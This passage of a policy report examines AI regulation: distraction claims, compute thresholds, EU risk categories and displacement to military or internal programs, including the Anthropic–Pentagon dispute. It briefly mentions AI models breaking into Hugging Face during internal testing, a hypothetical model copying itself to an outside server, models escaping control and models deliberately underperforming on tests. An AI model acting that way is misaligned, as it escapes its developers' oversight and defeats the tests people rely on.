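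The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until August 2026, so the Act's rules on systemic risk have almost no enforcement record. The penalties so far are therefore better evidence than the federal document counts for the complaint that regulation neglects catastrophic risks. A payment of $365,000 is also small enough to support the present-harms camp's view that companies have little to fear when they discriminate.

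### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about existential risks makes the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

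The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. All groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did fit the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. There was no such difference in the third experiment, which was larger.

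*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better, because the participants read a few headlines once and could rate both bias and extinction as serious without choosing between them. Legislators do have to choose, because they cannot spend the same afternoon on a bill about frontier models and one about hiring software.

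There is less evidence about governments, and it is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks concerned extreme dangers. The organisers said that international meetings suited global risks and that national governments and existing bodies could better handle the others. A proper test would compare how committees divided their hearings and staff between present harms and catastrophic risks before and after 2023. It would also have to account for the release of ChatGPT, which drew attention to every kind of AI risk.

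### What European experts put first

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned people closer to lawmaking. In mid-2024 they ran a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that explores disagreement among experts instead of pressing them to agree. The participants were 29 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives, 22 of whom took part in the first round.

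When asked to name up to three prominent risks to democratic societies, 55% chose the concentration of power in AI companies. Disinformation came next at about 45%, followed by discrimination at 41%. Only 23% chose the safety and security of advanced systems. The wording probably affected these answers, since disinformation is more obviously a threat to democracy than a laboratory accident is. When the experts ranked seven emerging issues in AI governance, the safety of advanced models came fourth, close behind the top three.

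On a later question about what would keep European AI rules effective as the technology changed, the top answer was enough money and staff for enforcement, which 84% of those who answered called important. Respondents who disagree about what AI governance should aim for therefore largely agree that enforcement needs enough resources. Someone worried about bias and someone worried about extinction can both support a larger AI Office, though they may expect it to hire different inspectors.

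The panel was small, and only two industry representatives answered the first round. Having so few industry respondents may help explain why 80% of the panel opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation.

### Values, probabilities and time

The argument between the camps combines three disagreements that different evidence could settle, or could not. Suppose a committee has time to pass one bill. A bill on medical AI already in use would certainly prevent 1,000 deaths. A bill on frontier models would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would kill 10 million people. If the chance of the disaster without the bill is p, the frontier bill prevents on average

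p × 0.1 × 10,000,000 = p × 1,000,000 deaths.

The frontier bill saves more lives if p is above 0.1%. Someone who puts p at 5% expects the bill to save 50,000 lives, while someone who puts p at 0.01% expects it to save 100. They can agree completely about ethics and still vote for different bills. They may also disagree about whether the frontier bill would remove a tenth of the risk or none of it.

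Experts differ widely on such probabilities. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. This may be because learning about the subject makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it.

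Better forecasts would not settle differences in values. Counting deaths leaves out the wrong done to someone who loses a job because of their race, and some people think a government should end injustices it knows about before it guards against uncertain catastrophes. Others give great weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent, so they think even a tiny probability of extinction matters.

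If the committee had time for both bills, it could pass both without settling either disagreement. The claim of distraction therefore matters most where time or money is fixed, as in a short legislative session or a regulator's annual budget.

### Measures that serve both sides

Incident reporting is useful whether one worries more about present harms or catastrophic risks. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single reporting system could therefore collect cases of both unlawful discrimination and failures that endanger many people. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting because it would help show whose forecast is right.

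Access for outside researchers can also serve both sides. A tester who can query a model freely can check whether it favours White job applicants and whether it helps users make a pathogen. But researchers who study discrimination also need employers' records of real applicants, and those who study loss of control need to see unreleased models, so a law that grants only one of these kinds of access favours one side.

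Both camps are even willing to stop some systems altogether. MIRI would halt the development of superhuman AI because it expects such systems to escape control. Gebru and Torres would have researchers abandon general-purpose AI because nobody can test it properly. Both might support a rule that bars companies from releasing a system until they can specify and test what it does, although MIRI would also want the rule to cover systems that companies use only internally.

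They are less likely to agree on strict licences for a few trusted developers, because these would strengthen the companies AI Now most wants to restrain.

Even with a shared reporting system, officials would have to choose which reports to investigate. An office that received 10,000 reports a year and could investigate 200 would need to decide whether a bank's biased lending should take priority over a model that had copied itself to an outside server.

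## Whether training-compute thresholds and risk categories keep track of danger

Regulators cannot examine every AI model, so legislators need a way to pick out the ones that deserve attention. For frontier models, they have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the risk itself. For other AI systems, the EU goes by what people use them for. Both methods are easy to apply, but either can direct a well-staffed regulator to the wrong systems.

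### Why regulators chose training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a standard language model before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Because the developer knows this before training, a regulator can require good security before there is a finished model to steal.

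Outsiders can also, in principle, check a developer's figure for training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed, 1,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. A cloud company could compare its own records of chip use with the developer's figure without seeing the model or its data.

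The EU relies on figures that developers report themselves, as the United States did, and neither has set up an independent technical check, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power consumption, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company that disguises its work.

Training compute was also once a good predictor of a model's ability. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which showed that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add compute and data. Models that predicted text better were usually better at practical tasks too. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts most universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70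 million at 10²⁶.

### The thresholds and their legal effect

| Rule | Threshold | Legal effect | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The model is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to report training plans, security measures and safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
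| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with compute above a threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. Caputo still expected the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because nothing else in the law gives officials such a clear cut-off.

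A badly placed threshold has mattered more since August 2026, when the European Commission's power to fine these developers took effect. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now also evaluate their models and restrict sales.

### How a fixed number loses its meaning

Suppose that a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, first appears in a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If training methods become g times as efficient every year, a developer can reproduce the ability t years later with

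10²⁵ ÷ gᵗ FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | Chip cost after two years, at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | About $780,000 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | About $2,000 |

The lower rate is close to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Rates as high as 60 come from attempts to measure how little compute later developers need to match an existing model, partly by using better data and copying its answers. Nobody knows which rate will apply to a particular dangerous ability. An ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would need less compute than the EU's threshold after about two years at the lower rate, and after less than seven months at the higher one.

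Developers can also spend compute when people use a model. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a success, which is often easy for a hacker. The 50 attempts use 50 times as much compute as one, but add nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model with 10²⁴ FLOP of training match one that would otherwise need 10²⁶. This has not been measured, but if it is possible, the EU threshold would miss the 10²⁴ FLOP model.

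A model can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers without repeating the larger model's training. Under the preamble to the AI Act, the training total should include compute used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model (train it further for particular purposes). Even so, the small model's total can be far below the large one's. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

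Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count compute from the main training run but not from fine-tuning. In the models they knew of, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute and never more than about 14%, except in one small robotics model. That advice is now outdated because developers have since put much more compute into teaching models to reason after the main run. California's law counts compute from both the main run and fine-tuning.

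Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had likely taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable OpenAI model. OpenAI had apparently gained more by training a smaller model to reason than by making the main training run larger. Both models were probably above the EU's compute threshold, so the law would have covered them anyway. But a threshold close to the frontier could cover GPT-4.5 and miss the more capable GPT-5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so GPT-5 may have been an exception.

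### Missed dangers and harmless models

A threshold can fail by missing a dangerous model, which is the bigger worry for critics who fear catastrophe, or by catching a harmless one, which is the bigger worry for critics who fear unnecessary paperwork.

Under the American order, developers had to report a model trained mainly on biological sequences if its training used more than 10²³ operations. Hooker (2024) writes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had used about six times that amount but did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could avoid the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Hooker gives the example of Galactica, a general science model that could work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as a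 biological model.

The number of models above the EU's training-compute threshold is growing quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing it, and a few more that had probably done so. By April 2026, tens more looked set to cross it within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. They expected a threshold that moved with the largest training run to cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

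An additional model that only matches the best of 2023 may still help a criminal. But an office that can examine 20 models thoroughly will have to examine 200 superficially or choose among them by some other method, and the threshold will then have done little to narrow down which models to examine.

### Hooker's critique and the defence of a first filter

Hooker thinks that compute thresholds in their current form are likely to fail. She points out that neither the EU nor the United States justified the threshold it chose. When she wrote, no model in use had reached the American threshold, although models far below it already produced biased text and leaked private data. Compute also doesn't measure a developer's precautions. If two developers use the same amount of compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, both models count as equally risky.

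Her evidence includes a public leaderboard on which the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one.

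At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her case to policymakers. One of her objections is that thresholds may penalise models that serve many languages, because each additional language takes more compute. Cohere's Aya is such a model, so her employer had an interest in the matter, though the objection may still be right.

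Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, reply that Hooker misunderstands what a threshold is for. They agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk. If each of these links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be only 0.8³, or about 0.51.

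Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute to decide which models get a closer look, and tests of each model to decide which safeguards it needs. A developer could drop costly precautions if the tests showed that they were unnecessary. The EU's rules for the largest online platforms use a similar filter, set at 45 million monthly users in the EU. They also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute, since a biased hiring tool, for example, is a problem however little compute went into it.

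Their defence works better for the harmless models a threshold catches than for the dangerous ones it misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 1,000 models in a year and ten are dangerous. A threshold selects 30 models for testing, including six of the dangerous ones, and the tests identify 90% of dangerous models. The regulator finds five or six dangerous models and releases most of the harmless ones from further duties. But it never tests the other four dangerous models, and better tests or larger fines would not help it find them. Testing all 1,000 models would uncover about nine of the ten, but the regulator would have to test about 33 times as many models.

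Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and danger to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. They cited estimates that improvements after the main training run could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but doubted that these would let a model skip several generations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been trained with the most compute. GPT-5 broke that pattern within a few years. The largest training runs may still be a sensible place to look for new abilities, even if they are a poor guide to where known dangers will spread.

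### Which way to move the EU's threshold

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also add benchmarks and indicators. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art but contains no formula for doing so.

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Researchers whom Ansari cites recommended 10²⁶ FLOP and regular reviews. But by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the duties on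 general-purpose models in place. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP.

Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is meant to catch. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a regulator that wants to keep catching models of the same ability must lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. A regulator that wants the threshold to keep pace with the largest training runs must raise it, because those runs had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. At that rate, the threshold would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶ in two years, 144 times the lowered one.

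Heim and Koessler see further reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Greater efficiency lets more small developers build capable models, so a lower threshold could burden many start-ups and academics. Society may also adapt, for instance by using AI to repair software before criminals can attack it, so that the same AI capability does less harm.

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a yearly examination of the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked on an index that combined compute with other measures of risk. This would give regulators a steadier workload, and they could change the index as new dangers appeared. But because the percentage is fixed, they would examine some models even in a year when all were harmless, and leave out many dangerous ones in a year when most were dangerous.

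Some advocates of a pause would use tests to adjust the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) keeps compute as the trigger because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. But if a new model matched the previous best on the tests with, for example, a fifth of the compute, regulators could cut the threshold to a fifth of its previous level. This would keep the threshold tied to ability, provided that the tests measured ability well and developers reported their compute honestly.

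### How computers outran export limits

The United States had similar trouble with computer exports in the 1990s. It limited the speed of computers that companies could sell to certain countries without a licence, so that the machines would not help foreign armies and weapons programmes. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second.

For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit was 7,000 in 1996. The government raised it to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, about 27 times the 1996 figure. Ordinary computers kept catching up with limits meant for specialised machines. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer and boasted that the government classed it as a weapon.

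Congress slowed the changes by requiring a 180-day wait before a higher limit took effect, and later cut the wait to 60 days. In 2006 the government replaced its measure of speed because the old one suited modern machines poorly.

Officials raised these limits because fast computers had become too common to control, even though those computers were still useful to weapons designers. This failure differs from the one that most worries critics of AI thresholds. A government that keeps raising an AI threshold to hold down the number of regulated models could also end up exempting models that are still dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because crossing the EU's threshold brings duties and does not stop a sale. Compute may also remain easier to control while only a few companies can make the best chips, though that period may be short.

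### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request in 2025, advised against relying on training compute alone. It called compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes and updating them over time.

| Trigger | Main advantage | What it can miss |
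|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers know it before training | Efficient models, and abilities gained from compute spent in use |
| Capability tests | They measure something closer to the danger | Abilities that testers fail to draw out or do not think to test |
| Company size | It is easy to check and can cover all of a company's models | A dangerous model from a small company |
| Number of users | It indicates how many people a failure could affect | Models that a company uses only internally |

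Heim and Koessler list several problems with using capability tests instead of compute thresholds. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, and a test can miss an ability that the model has. Developers can choose favourable tests, and a model might deliberately do badly. Tests also come too late to protect the start of a training run. A regulator could require tests at intervals during training, but it would still need a way to decide which developers must run them.

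Company size is simpler, and California combines it with compute. But a small company that distils a dangerous model can escape both conditions.

The number of users tracks the risk of widespread harms, such as dependence on chatbots, better than the risk of rare disasters. The AI Act treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign of high impact. But counting customers would not have alerted a regulator to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A regulator worried about both kinds of harm could cover any model that meets at least one of several criteria, but would then have more models to examine.

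### Whether the EU's use categories reflect risk

For most applications, the EU considers intended use rather than compute. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating systems according to the risks they pose. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine that manufacturers could fit into many machines.

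Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, disputes the description of the EU's AI Act as risk-based. He argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that a risk-based law should estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, and weigh that risk against the technology's benefits. The AI Act instead sorts systems into categories legislators fixed in advance, with little empirical evidence and no proper weighing of benefits. Ebers would rely more on assessing individual cases.

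Software that sets a person's price for life or health insurance is on the high-risk list, while software that prices home or car insurance is not. The use of health data may justify the difference, but whether a system is listed does not depend on how many customers it affects or how often it makes mistakes. A small health insurer's accurate program can therefore face stricter rules than a large car insurer's faulty one. Companion chatbots are also generally not on the list, although millions of people may come to depend on them.

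The law allows some adjustment. A developer can show that a listed system performs only a narrow task and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The Commission can add uses within the areas already on the list, but adding a new area requires legislation. The July 2026 amendments also clarified that an AI component of a product does not count as a safety component if it only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure could endanger someone's health or safety.

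Fixed categories can be defended on much the same practical grounds as compute thresholds. A company can check whether its product is on a list before building it, whereas an individual assessment costs money and can be disputed. Ebers's approach would also need regulators who could judge thousands of assessments, most of them written by the companies themselves. A compromise would keep the list as a first filter but add or remove systems based on evidence. The EU would then need to collect data on the harm done by both listed and unlisted systems.

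## Whether strict civilian rules move development to military, secret or foreign programs

Even a well-chosen threshold or list applies only to developers the regulator can reach. Displacement is the movement of AI development from regulated civilian companies to military, secret or foreign programs. Developers might use a legal exemption, usually the one for military work, keep a model inside a company or state laboratory so that duties tied to its release never apply, or move to another country. Critics fear that strict rules would then result in the same AI with less oversight.

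### When displacement makes a rule backfire

The critics' best argument is that strict civilian rules could move AI development to places where regulators can't inspect it. Customers, journalists and outside researchers find faults in a released model that its developer missed, but they never see a secret one. Armies want performance and can keep their accidents secret. A catastrophe would cross borders, so a country that drove its developers away would still face the danger but could no longer inspect them. The least careful developers would also have the most reason to leave. 1a3orn's story describes research moving abroad, and Bostrom includes this kind of move in his list of ways a pause could fail.

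How much displacement a rule can tolerate depends on how much good it does. Suppose that the rule makes the development that stays less dangerous by a share s, that a share d of development moves, and that whatever moves becomes k times as dangerous as before. If the original danger is 1, the new total is

(1 − d) × (1 − s) + d × k.

When k is at least 1, the rule backfires if d is greater than s ÷ (s + k − 1). The table gives this break-even share for some invented cases.

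| Effect on development that stays | Displaced work is twice as dangerous | Displaced work is five times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Danger falls by 40% | 29% | 9% |
| Danger falls by 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Danger does not change | Any displacement | Any displacement |

A well-aimed rule can still be worth having if it pushes a good deal of development into military, secret or foreign programs, but a strict rule aimed at the wrong risk has no benefit to offset that shift. Weakly enforced rules displace less development, because few developers would bother to escape a rule they could ignore.

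### Military and national-security exemptions

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company does the work. The reasons given in the preamble, which is reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, are that national security remains each member state's responsibility and that international law is a better framework for lethal force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a similar exemption.

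A developer can use this exemption only if a military or security customer will pay for the system and nobody uses it for anything else. The Act applies to systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, and to military systems later used for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily. When an army buys a civilian product, the army's use is exempt, but the seller must still meet the Act's requirements for the product.

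These conditions make the exemption less attractive than it looks. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) points out that security agencies may lack the money and skill to build AI without industry. Suppliers would then have to develop one system for exempt customers and another for everyone else, which might not be profitable. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a national-security exception covers only purely governmental activity, so data protection law may still apply when private companies are involved. Civil society groups worry more that governments will stretch "national security" to cover border control.

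Frontier models are the hardest to develop under the military exemption alone because they cost so much to train. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, at most a fifth of the cost of a $1 billion training run. A developer therefore needs civilian customers unless a government pays for the whole program, which the United States could afford to do.

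Strict civilian rules can hardly explain the growth of military AI in the United States, because President Trump revoked the federal reporting rules for frontier models in January 2025. That July, the Pentagon offered four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, and it asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 budget year. In the EU, AI rules and military budgets increased together, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a much better explanation for the spending than the AI Act. Member states spent €343 billion on defence in 2024, 19% more than the year before.

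Exempt programs still have their own rules. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The defense secretary can change that directive without congressional approval.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed over who could limit the military's use of Claude. The US government and military had used Claude since 2024, including for classified work. Anthropic's terms barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being allowed to use any technology it bought for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

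Anthropic refused to drop its limits. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term officials normally reserve for companies tied to hostile countries. Hegseth gave his department six months to remove Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also wrote that the Defense Department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under a different statute. The court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency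 and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths.

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, while the Washington majority read the statute in its case as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter.

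The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

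The courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, and no AI safety law was at issue. Existing law and the Pentagon's own policies set the limits on military use. Anthropic could impose stricter limits only while the Pentagon would buy on its terms, and the Pentagon has since signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Days before he labelled Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

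The dispute also showed how much the Pentagon depends on civilian developers. It announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude, weeks after its deadline. Staff were still using it about a week earlier for intelligence work and operations against Iran, according to a BBC report in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Claude was hard to remove because it was built into Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence. As long as armies buy commercial models, civilian rules on how companies train and secure those models will affect military AI too.

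The customer left because of a company's contract terms, so regulation did not cause this move. But a government that would not accept a supplier's limits might also reject a civilian regulator's.

### Models that stay inside a company

Many AI laws borrow from product law, in which a maker's duties begin when a product reaches the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this approach fits frontier AI badly, because a company can use an unreleased model to analyse private user data or moderate content. The company might also have the model write code for its successor, and the public would see none of these uses.

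The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Whether it covers a model that employees use every day "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use, which suggests that such a model is covered. But the preamble suggests an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either side about a model that writes code for the next commercial model.

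Hiding a model from regulators by not releasing it makes sense for a company only if private use is worth more than the lost sales. That was once rare, but a model that speeds up AI research may be worth keeping. The company already has the chips, electricity and staff, so the main limits are lost revenue and the risk that employees will reveal the model. The company can also use the model privately for six months and then sell it, which delays any duties tied to release by six months.

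The break-in at Hugging Face during an internal test shows that the period before a model's release can be dangerous. It does not show that OpenAI was avoiding regulation, because every careful developer tests a model before release, and a law requiring more testing would keep the model inside the company longer.

Legislators have begun to address internal use of AI models. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who oversees them. Such reports would cost little compared with moving a company. But regulators have no reliable independent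 way to find out which internal models exist, and a model may change between reports.

### Secret state programs

A government could also train a frontier model in secret. Peter Barnett of MIRI, in *The Closing Window* (2026), considers this as a threat to an international ban on training above a compute threshold. (He is not the Barnett who wrote about an indefinite pause.) Governments might stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres and classified research programs. Even an honest government might struggle to prove that it had no secret program.

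Training a frontier model in secret is difficult for now. It may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, and a few factories make almost all of them. A hundred thousand such chips need roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling, so a large site would be hard to hide from satellites. So few researchers can advance the frontier that rivals might also notice if many of them stopped publishing.

These limits apply mainly to training. A finished model can run on a few chips, so a government that stole one would not need a huge data centre to use it. If AI automated AI research, the shortage of researchers would also matter less. A training ban would therefore be easiest to enforce before such models existed.

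### Moving abroad

Moving abroad helps a developer escape a law only if the law depends on where the work is done. The EU's AI Act depends mostly on where the customers are. It applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. The preamble says the second rule exists to prevent circumvention. A developer that moved from Paris to Singapore would also have to give up its EU business to escape the Act. If that business were a fifth of its revenue, leaving would cost a large developer far more than the maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, which is 3% of revenue.

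A national ban on large training runs would be easier to escape, because it would apply to the place of training. A developer could avoid it by training abroad, but would still need permission to export its chips, a site with enough power, and staff willing to move. Companies also build abroad for reasons other than regulation. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, when the United States had no federal limits on training. Capital, energy and diplomacy explain that choice better than regulation does.

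In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, Frazier (2025) warned that burdensome rules in New York would make bad actors more likely to work elsewhere or use foreign models, but gave no data. Threats to leave are not much better evidence. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and in September OpenAI announced an office in Dublin.

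No leading developer is known to have moved frontier training out of a country because of AI law. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but reportedly did so mainly because of American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

The best example of regulation moving AI development is Uber's transfer of self-driving cars from California to Arizona. In December 2016, Uber tested the cars in San Francisco without the required state permit, which cost $150. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor had invited the company. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators mainly blamed the inattentive safety driver, but also cited Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

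This is close to what critics predict, on a small scale. But Uber had only 16 cars, which were easy to move, other companies kept testing in California, and Uber obtained a Californian permit within three months. The rule was also sensible and cheap to follow, so Uber's refusal to comply is better evidence about Uber than about the rule.

### European product delays

After the European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, predicted that American developers would delay or withhold their latest models in Europe. It added that Europeans might then lack AI tools to defend themselves against other AI. Several well-known products have reached Europe late.

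| Product | First launch | EU launch | Law the company or regulator cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Meta did not license them to EU developers | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |

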